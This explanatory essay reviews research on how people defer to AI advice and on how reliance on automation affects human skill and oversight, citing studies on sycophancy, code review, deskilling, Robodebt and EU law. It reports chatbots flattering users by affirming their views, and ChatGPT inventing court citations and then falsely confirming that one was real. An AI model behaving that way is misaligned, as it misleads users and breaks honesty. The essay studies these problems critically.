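*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies of people in the UK. The studies used dilemmas like that of a man who promises to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. Participants marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic.

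In the first study, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o had written all of it, but some participants believed the author was a human with a doctorate in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 to 15 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice, and the supposed author made no reliable difference. Participants still rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT. The study was too small to show that the two were equally influential, since its results are compatible with a gap of eight points in either direction.

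The second study tested whether a chatbot's record matters. The 490 participants each answered a dilemma, then asked a chatbot called AdviceAI about other problems. It gave some participants useful advice and others nonsense, such as recommending interpretive dance and potted plants to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. Participants then read a coherent case for one side of the original dilemma and answered it again. The table shows the statistical model's estimates of how far their answers moved.

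| | Chatbot had been useful | Chatbot had given nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| It recommended the altruistic option | 6 points more altruistic | 11 points more altruistic |
| It recommended the selfish option | 18 points more selfish | 18 points more selfish |

The nonsense did not reliably reduce the chatbot's influence, although people noticed it. They rated the quality of the chatbot's advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the useful version. After the coherent answer, the rating rose to about zero. By contrast, in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, most students who learned that a chatbot had been wrong four times stopped changing answers they were sure of when it disagreed. Perhaps people felt able to judge advice about a laptop themselves, so the chatbot's record seemed less relevant.

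In the third study, the chatbot recommended the selfish option to all 663 participants, but the justification differed by group. One group read ordinary reasons, such as what the extra $100 could buy. Another read the recommendation with no reasons, padded with a neutral summary of the dilemma. A third read absurd reasons, including a claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at the lower price.

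Going by the reported averages, answers moved about 10 points towards the recommendation when it came with ordinary reasons and 7 points when it came with none, a difference that could be due to chance. When the reasons were absurd, answers moved 7 points away from the recommendation. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this reversal and advise caution about it.

### Whether people were deferring

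Landes and colleagues conclude that people decide whether to defer to moral advice one answer at a time. The chatbot did not lose influence after giving nonsense, and its advice was no more persuasive with ordinary reasons than with none. They take this as evidence that people were neither relying on the chatbot's reputation nor weighing its reasons. Instead, people were probably responding to the recommendation itself, and rejecting it only when the text around it was obviously silly. They describe this as a rule of thumb that the advice "seems good enough".

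The comparison between ordinary reasons and no reasons was too imprecise to show whether ordinary reasons made a difference. Given how much people's answers varied, ordinary reasons could have added anything from nothing to about seven points.

The dilemmas were also so familiar that participants could supply the reasons themselves. The appeal of an extra $100 is obvious, and the neutral summary mentioned the higher offer again. A bare recommendation may have prompted people to think of the same arguments the chatbot gave others. In Jones and colleagues' experiments with factual questions, a bare answer persuaded far fewer students than a conversation did. Those students may have been less able to think of reasons for a wrong answer in physics.

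Another possibility is that some answers in the third study would have moved towards the middle even without advice, because people's first answers were mostly on the altruistic side. The study had no group that answered twice without advice, so this can't be ruled out. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because altruistic advice in the second study made answers more altruistic.

Even so, I doubt that participants were weighing the reasons carefully. They rated the ordinary reasons as better than the bare recommendation and said the reasons made them rethink more, yet their answers moved by similar amounts. A 2026 study by Krügel and colleagues, which Landes and colleagues cite, also found that a short justification did not make advice on a life-and-death dilemma more persuasive. I think deference is the most likely explanation for at least part of the effect. But participants may defer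 to any recommendation that sounds sensible, since neither the supposed author nor the chatbot's record made a reliable difference.

The shifts were fairly small. In the third study, people given ordinary reasons or no reasons started about 75 points from the selfish end of the scale and moved about 8 points towards it, or 11% of the way. People moved roughly 40% of the way towards an algorithm's estimates in the experiments by Logg and colleagues. The comparison is rough, because the moral advice never named a point on the scale, but it fits the idea that people defer less on moral questions. Most participants said that the chatbot had not affected their answers, so asking them directly would have missed much of its influence.

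### Advice about giving money away

People sometimes trust AI advisers at least as much as human ones. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. The 572 participants included those who gave the human advice.

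People rated the chatbot much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The format may explain why Myers and Everett found something different. Maier and colleagues gave people a live conversation, in which the chatbot wrote an average of 525 words and the human advisers wrote 65. The chatbot also gave more facts and reasons for its recommendations.

But the amounts people donated did not reliably differ. They gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These results are consistent with the chatbot reducing donations by as much as £10, so they are not strong evidence that it had no effect.

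The chatbot may have had little influence because it mostly went along with what people already preferred. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Yet when the researchers asked the same model to make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. If it had recommended giving the full amount in the conversations, the experiment would have been a much better test of whether people defer to it.

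### Political arguments and perceived bias

A chatbot can also change people's minds by giving them information they lacked. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed the belief with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Among people who received no warning about bias, agreement with the belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale after three rounds of conversation. About 34% of this group no longer agreed with it at all or had adopted the opposite view.

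Other participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party. In this group, agreement fell by only 0.86 points, or 28% less, and 22% of people abandoned the belief.

If people had changed their minds only because they thought ChatGPT was neutral, the warning should have removed more of the effect. Much of the effect therefore seems to have come from the arguments, although some participants may not have believed the warning.

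The warning may also have had more effect than the 28% suggests. DiGiuseppe and Robison chose people who agreed at least moderately with a belief, and some would probably have agreed less strongly if asked again without any persuasion. The study had no group without a persuasive conversation, so the size of this drop is unknown. If it was 0.2 points both with and without the warning, the conversation itself reduced agreement by 1.00 point without the warning and 0.66 with it, which is 34% less.

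People who received the strongest warning wrote more to the chatbot and argued back more, so their view of the chatbot seems to have changed how they treated its arguments. They may have been examining the arguments more carefully or just defending their party. The study did not vary the quality of the arguments, so it can't show which.

People persuaded by an argument can still be deferring, because even someone who follows it carefully may take its facts on trust. The fluoride voter could judge for herself whether a large fall in tooth decay would justify treating everyone's water, but believe the figure for that fall only because the chatbot gave it. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites a large 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues in which chatbots were most persuasive when instructed to provide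 a lot of information, and greater persuasiveness sometimes came with lower accuracy.

Wise and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot can influence people by appealing to different values while using the same facts. Their 336 participants discussed US defence spending with one of three chatbots, which argued for lower spending, argued for higher spending or stayed neutral. On average, people's preferences moved in the direction their chatbot favoured. But a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that argued for lower spending, and more than half of liberals resisted the one that argued for higher spending. Some of those who resisted took up stronger versions of their original positions. The study was exploratory, and its results exclude about a third of the people recruited, mostly because of connection errors, short conversations or unfinished surveys.

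### A claim of lasting moral change

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* that a five-minute conversation with a chatbot can change moral judgments for at least two weeks. They recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, who rated the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promoted a relative who had performed badly. After rating four of the acts, participants discussed them with a chatbot that tried to change their judgments. After rating the other four, they chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

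When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average among 26 people rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings hardly changed after the neutral conversations.

The design makes these results hard to interpret. The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time, so high ratings would probably have fallen somewhat, and low ratings risen, without any persuasion. The neutral condition combined high and low ratings, so these movements could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that an additional analysis ruled out this explanation, but randomly assigning which side the chatbot argued would have been more convincing.

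The neutral conversations also did not mention the acts, so part of the change could come from thinking about them for five minutes. Only 47 people gave ratings two weeks later. Teng and colleagues write that the effects grew during that time, but the ratings did not change reliably between the end of the conversation and the follow-up. The chatbot had no consistent effect on how severely participants thought people should be punished for the acts.

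Landes and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment on factual beliefs by Costello and colleagues, in which conversations with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%. The reduction had not changed significantly after two months. Those conversations gave people evidence they could remember. Landes and colleagues think the shifts in their own studies may be fairly short-lived, because people seem to have responded to the recommendation rather than the reasons.

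### Chatbots that agree with the user

A doctor who preferred penicillin could not make MYCIN take that preference into account except by entering false information about the patient. Chatbot users often state their opinions when they ask a question. A sycophantic chatbot may repeat those opinions in better prose and with more arguments. Users might then become more certain because they mistake their own views for independent support.

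Suppose a voter is 60% sure that a fluoride trial found harm. An independent adviser confirms 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If the adviser agrees with her, she should become 86% sure. If a sycophantic chatbot confirms 90% of true claims and 80% of false ones, its agreement should make her only 63% sure. She will be far too confident if she gives the chatbot's agreement the same weight as the adviser's.

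In the donation experiment, Maier and colleagues found that the chatbot affirmed what the person was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47%. Neither the chatbot nor the human advisers challenged people much.

Sycophancy may affect how people behave after a quarrel. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which participants whose chatbot took their side in a conflict with another person were less willing to repair the relationship than those whose chatbot did not. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the experiment compared the sycophantic chatbot with one designed to be the opposite, not with having no chatbot, so some of the difference could come from the critical chatbot persuading people to make amends.

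The evidence on political views is mixed. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) found that standard chatbots did not affect attitudes to four highly polarised issues, but versions designed to agree or disagree with users sometimes did.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment gives the best reason to doubt that ordinary sycophancy pushes people towards extremes. Their standard chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning, but it still brought people with opposite leanings closer together. A more sycophantic version, with a difference of 59 points, moderated views less but did not reliably drive people further apart than having no chatbot. Of 249 researchers who predicted the standard chatbot's effect, 82% expected it to drive people apart.

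A reply that mostly agrees with someone can still mention an objection they hadn't considered. The standard chatbot improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with right answers. On tasks that depended on preferences, it increased their confidence that they had chosen well by the same amount, but nobody could check whether that confidence was justified. Many of the tasks were unfamiliar economic choices, and people may be less open to objections when defending a political conviction or their own conduct in a quarrel.

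People do not always prefer an adviser that agrees with them. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred sycophantic chatbots to ones that pushed back. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people choose among three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas. The most common choice, at 40%, was the adviser that appealed to the values they cared about more but recommended the option those values seemed to count against. The researchers used a questionnaire to infer which option each person would favour, so some participants may have agreed with the recommendation.

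### Warnings about sycophancy

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether a warning can protect people from a sycophantic chatbot. Their 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Participants saw either no label, a banner stating that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

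The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI made no reliable difference. The two warnings reduced trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and made people less inclined to use it again. But the warnings did not reliably change how much people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

The warnings may have had a modest effect on people's judgment that the study failed to detect. On average, people who saw them felt less in the right by 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations. The true effect could be as large as about 0.2, which is above the 0.15 that Ibrahim and colleagues had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. Everyone also talked to the same sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much influence a warning could have removed.

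The warning about political bias had a clearer effect in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. People who were told that the chatbot favoured their opponents had a reason to resist it. People warned about sycophancy have to doubt a chatbot that agrees with them, which is probably harder. The experiments also differed in subject and in what the chatbot was meant to do, so this explanation is only a guess.

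People's opinion of an answer may also be a poor guide to its influence when nobody warns them. For *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025) recruited 937 Americans to discuss topics such as immigration and highway repairs with ChatGPT. People rated more complex answers less favourably, but those answers were associated with more positive changes in attitude to the topic. The researchers did not randomise the complexity of the answers, so something else about the conversations may explain both results.

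### Effects on the range of opinion

Opinions could become more alike if many people consult a few similar chatbots. Suppose everyone moves a fraction w of the way from their own view to the chatbot's answer, where w is the weight of advice. A sycophantic chatbot, in turn, moves its answer a fraction s of the way towards each user's view. The spread of opinion after everyone has consulted it, as a share of the original spread, is

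1 − w × (1 − s)

If s is 0, everyone gets the same answer and the spread shrinks the most. If s is 1, the chatbot only repeats each person's view, so the spread stays the same, though people may become more certain.

Suppose support for fluoridation in the town averages 48 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and the chatbot would answer 70 if it knew nothing about the user. If w is 0.2 and s is 0.5, average support rises to 50.2 and the standard deviation falls to 18. If opinions follow a bell curve, the share of residents above 50 rises from 46% to just over 50%. The 10% fall in the spread would be hard to notice, but the result of the vote could change.

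The figure of 0.22 standard deviations from Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is some evidence that opinions converge. It measures the gap between the average choices of people with opposite leanings, so it doesn't show whether opinions became less varied within each side. Some of the convergence was probably useful learning, since the chatbot also made people more accurate. Sourati and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper, cited by Teng and colleagues, that language models make human expression and thought more uniform.

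In the donation experiment, by contrast, the model gave the same answer every time the researchers asked it directly, but its suggestions to participants varied about as much as those of the human advisers, with standard deviations of £18.40 and £16.30 respectively. The formula predicts this if the chatbot adapts a lot to each user. The defence-spending experiment by Wise and colleagues suggests another limit on uniformity, because chatbots that appeal to different values can move people in different directions. If people start choosing chatbots that match their politics, each side could become more uniform while the two sides move further apart.

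The effect also depends on what the chatbots replace. People in a town where everyone reads the same newspaper may get a wider range of views from a chatbot, while people who used to argue with their neighbours may get a narrower range. These experiments mostly measured single sessions, so they can't show how opinion across a town would change over several years.

People could come to know more similar arguments even if they disagree as much as before. A chatbot might give supporters and opponents of fluoridation the same few points about teeth and safety, and seldom mention consent. A town could then remain evenly divided while fewer residents on either side had considered whether it should treat everyone's water without their consent.

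## What happens to human skill and authority

However much a chatbot influences a person's vote on fluoride, that person still casts it. Officials and professionals who rely on a machine also keep the formal decision, but they may stop doing most of the work behind it. A council officer who used to write her own reports might start reviewing a machine's drafts instead. As the drafts arrive faster, she gives each one less attention. After a few years, she may struggle to write a report unaided, and her employer may expect her to justify every change to a draft, which would make her approval a formality.

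The evidence for these steps comes from different occupations, so it doesn't show that one step leads to the next. Software companies keep the best records of how people review machine drafts, while most of the evidence on skill loss comes from auditing, medicine and short experiments with chatbots.

### When drafts outnumber reviewers

To change a company's code, a programmer usually submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can review before anyone merges them into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

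The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably did not cause all of this increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. By the end of this period, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

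| Share of pull requests | Early in the study | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one human | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a human who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a human without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

People were still reviewing more than before. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. If the percentages cover the same periods, the number of pull requests that received a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, and the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

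Reviewers did not seem to trust a change more because AI had written it. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-authored ones were about as likely to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments. So human review probably fell more because of the volume of work and the company's decision to send much of it to automated reviewers than because people deferred to AI. AI-authored changes also took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging, but that includes waiting time, so it doesn't show that reviewers spent longer reading them.

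The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. Some of the missing human reviews may have been of little value, and the AI reviewers may have caught errors that people used to catch. But programmers reverse a change only if someone notices a serious fault, so the reversal rate misses many defects and is weak evidence of whether the code will be hard to maintain. Review also teaches programmers how their colleagues' code works, and they may not notice they lack that knowledge until something breaks.

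This was one company, with an unusually generous AI budget. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use throughout the period. The rate for pull requests with traceable AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific contributors produced it. For one group, called fleet operators, the share of work that people reviewed fell below 30%, or to 40% in repositories that stayed active throughout, but it had been only about half even before AI agents were in use.

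Evidence from open-source projects is also mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a human with AI were closed without an explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that the work of four out of five AI agents received more comments than human work, although projects merged it faster.

Bad code often fails a test or crashes, which gives a company some protection when its reviewers are overloaded. A council officer who approves ten chatbot-drafted policy reports a week has no such protection, because no failed test or crash will reveal that a report on fluoridation omits the objection about consent.

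### Invented citations in court

Court filings show what happens when professionals don't check even the easily checked parts of an answer. In the best-known case, from 2023, the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. The brief cited several court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz could not practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, without reading the decisions it cited. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had said yes. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm.

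A lawyer can find out whether a decision exists by searching a legal database, usually within a few minutes. The search is almost certain to expose a false citation, which can lose a lawyer money and clients. Under the earlier formula, these are all reasons to check, so the lawyers in these cases presumably thought an error was very unlikely or did not consider the possibility.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It listed more than 500 cases by November 2025 and has grown since. We can't tell from the count how often lawyers fail to check, because nobody knows how many filings used AI and contained no false citations. Many of the cases also involve people who represented themselves and had no legal training. Some of the growth may reflect judges and opposing lawyers looking harder for invented material,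 but the database still leaves out invented citations that no court noticed.

It probably also understates subtler errors, because an opponent can detect an invented case with a search but has to read a real one closely to see that a brief has misdescribed it.

### The theory of technology dominance

Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton were already worried in 1998 about what advisory programs would do to professional skill. Accounting firms had invested heavily in expert systems and then largely abandoned them. Arnold and Sutton's theory of technology dominance tried to explain why professionals had relied so little on these systems and what would happen to those who did rely on them. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) reviews the theory's eight propositions and the studies that tested them.

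The first four propositions predict when people will rely on a system. People with little experience rely on it more. Experienced people rely on it mainly when the task is complex, they know the system well and its reasoning seems to match their own. The next two propositions predict the quality of decisions. A novice using a system built for experts risks deciding badly, because she may enter the wrong information and can't tell whether the advice is reasonable. An expert using the same system should make better decisions than she would alone.

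According to the last two propositions, long-term use of such a system erodes users' skills and slows the growth of knowledge across the profession. Experts can lose skills they stop using, and novices may never acquire those skills because the system does the work they would have learned from.

Much of the evidence comes from auditing. In *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users* (2008), Dowling, Leech and Moroney tested auditors from three large international firms whose software gave different amounts of guidance. According to Sutton and colleagues, auditors from firms with highly restrictive software, which leads the user through fixed steps, were significantly worse at identifying risks on their own. But the firms may also have differed in hiring and training, and with only three firms it is hard to isolate the effect of the software. Dowling and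 colleagues call the study exploratory.

An experiment by McCall and colleagues gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. One group of management accountants learned with a searchable knowledge system, and another learned by looking things up on paper. The first group did better on projects during the course, but several weeks later, without any materials, they remembered less and performed worse than the paper group.

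In the clearest example of experienced staff losing a skill, a company's finance department introduced a system to handle a tax-planning task. A few years later the company discontinued the system and asked the same staff to resume the work, but they could no longer do it. This is a single case without a comparison group, and a different company might have kept its staff in practice.

Sutton and Arnold devised the theory, so their judgment that it has held up well deserves some caution. They acknowledge that recent results give less support to the idea that experts benefit from these systems, and they attribute this to systems that don't involve the expert enough. They also accept that it is hard to test whether a profession's knowledge has stopped growing, since nobody knows how it would have developed without the systems.

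### Doctors without their AI

To show that a machine has reduced someone's skill, a researcher needs to know how well she would perform if she had never used it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines a skilling effect, which for accuracy can be written as

skilling effect = unaided accuracy after using the aid − unaided accuracy if she had never used it

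A negative result means that she has lost skill or failed to gain skill she would otherwise have gained. Researchers cannot measure the same person's skill both with and without past use of the aid, so they need a comparable group that never used it. The most widely discussed study of deskilling had no such group.

That study, published by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025, concerned colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations in the three months afterwards. The fall of six percentage points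 could plausibly be as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5.

Other things may have changed at the same time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published criticisms. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find, and Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

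Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in a Norwegian trial and did not find it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, they followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

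| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After allowing for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no reliable change between the first and last columns for either group. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. The experienced doctors' results could have fallen by about five points, nearly as much as in Poland. The AI had not helped the experienced doctors while it was on, so they may never have come to depend on it. The result for the inexperienced doctors is even less certain, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

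AI might help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) conclude that Polish trainees who learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but they reviewed past records of only six doctors.

Even if the fall in the first Polish study was real, the doctors may have remembered how to recognise an adenoma but, after months with a machine that pointed things out, looked less carefully when it was off. That would still harm patients, but doctors could probably recover their concentration sooner than a lost skill.

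### People without their chatbot

The same question arises about the best experiments on chatbots. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 Americans. Some participants solved a series of problems with access to GPT-5, and others worked alone. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three additional problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

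| | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues left out people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could pass that test by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had the chatbot. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before introducing the chatbot, and the gap was 6 points instead of 17. That experiment's difference in skipping could be due to chance.

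These results can't show the loss of an established skill, because people don't forget how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour. People with the chatbot had practised less and tried less hard. Skipping would account for about half of the gap in each experiment if they would have solved every extra problem they skipped. They may also have put less effort into the problems they attempted. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and more tiring. They tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day.

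How people used the chatbot may matter. In the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated from the start.

In another randomised experiment, reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used an AI assistant on a workplace problem did no worse when they later answered questions without it, and those with less education did slightly better. These questions were about the problem they had just worked on, whereas Liu and colleagues set new problems. So using an assistant may help people learn about one problem without preparing them any better for others.

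A longer study involved judgments closer to those a voter makes. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged over a month whether news items were real or fake. In each session they judged some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone. The conversations raised accuracy by 21% on average, but accuracy on the new items was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start.

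Rani and colleagues warn that AI may weaken people's ability to spot false news. Yet accuracy at the start of each session, before people used the chatbot, did not change significantly over the month. If people had been losing the skill, this accuracy should have fallen too. They may instead have become tired or careless by the end of later sessions. Everyone used the chatbot, so there is no comparison group to show how accuracy would have changed without it.

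*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) describes a study that could help show whether teams get worse at checking work themselves when they use a checking tool. An employer would give the tool to its teams in random order and regularly test each team without it. Each test would need more than 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, because that many would still measure a team's ability too imprecisely to reveal a decline of the size the paper considers.

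For contested questions, such a test could require people who had relied on a chatbot for a year to read two conflicting trials and explain, without help, why the results differ, or to state the best objection to their own view.

### Robodebt

A reviewer who keeps her skill may still lack the authority to use it. In Allegheny County, call workers needed a supervisor's approval to override the highest risk label. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) describe experienced auditors who felt that their firm's software kept them from focusing on the areas they would have chosen from their own knowledge. An Australian government program went further by making members of the public prove that its calculations were wrong.

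Australia pays unemployment and student benefits every two weeks and reduces them when the recipient earns money. Recipients report their earnings for each fortnight, while the tax office holds a total for the year. The welfare department had long compared the two records. When they disagreed, an officer investigated, often by asking the employer for payroll records, before deciding whether the person owed anything.

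In 2016, after a trial the year before, the department automated most of this work. It sent letters asking people to go online and confirm or correct the tax office's figure. If someone didn't reply, or couldn't produce payslips that might be several years old, the program spread their annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt. Australians called the scheme Robodebt. The department had previously started about 20,000 of these reviews a year, and at its peak the new system started about that many a week.

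Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and correctly reported no earnings while she received benefits in the second half. The program would spread her income over all 26 fortnights, calculate that she had earned A$1,000 in each, including those for which she had reported nothing, and issue a demand for some of her benefits back. An officer who saw her payslips would have spotted the mistake at once.

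So the department had removed both the officer who gathered the evidence and the judgment made before demanding money. Other human checks remained but did not stop the scheme. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way might be unlawful. In 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled several times that averaging was not enough to establish a debt. The department neither appealed those rulings nor applied them to everyone else.

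In November 2019, in a court case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. A judge later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of that. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts. In 2023 the commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

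The program worked as its designers intended, so people were not trusting a malfunctioning machine. Putting an official back at the end of the process would not have been enough, because an official who saw only the averaged figure and had to review hundreds a day would have approved most of them. Officers had protected people before 2016 because they could obtain other evidence and had the authority to drop a case.

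### What the law requires

European law has restricted fully automated decisions since the 1990s. The current rule is Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on them if those decisions are based solely on automated processing. Exceptions include explicit consent, but even then the person can usually contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

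The word "solely" seems to let an organisation escape the rule by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. The EU's highest court narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score to decide whether to grant a loan. European regulators also say that human involvement must be meaningful, which requires someone with the authority and competence to change the result.

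Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on them (which the Act calls "automation bias"), and override or stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, public benefits and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

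Awareness of automation bias may not achieve much, because in experiments general warnings had inconsistent effects on how often people accepted an AI's errors. The Act requires two people to verify a match separately for some uses of facial recognition and similar systems. Skitka found that a second crew member did not reduce errors in a flight simulator, though separate checks may work better than shared ones.

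California applied the same principle to employment in 2026, when it banned employers from leaving the decision to fire someone to AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill the year before. The ban should ensure that a person considers each firing, but its wider effect will depend on how much a manager has to do before the decision no longer counts as the AI's alone. If clicking a button is enough, employers can comply without changing much.

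Article 22 and the California ban protect people from decisions about them as individuals. They don't require a town council to examine the evidence on fluoride before it adopts a chatbot's recommendation.

### Who takes the blame

Requiring a human signature could make things worse if the person who signs has little control over the outcome. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, and in her comparison the nearest human protects the company and its technology by absorbing the blame.

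In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators had called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and criticised Uber for failing to guard against it.

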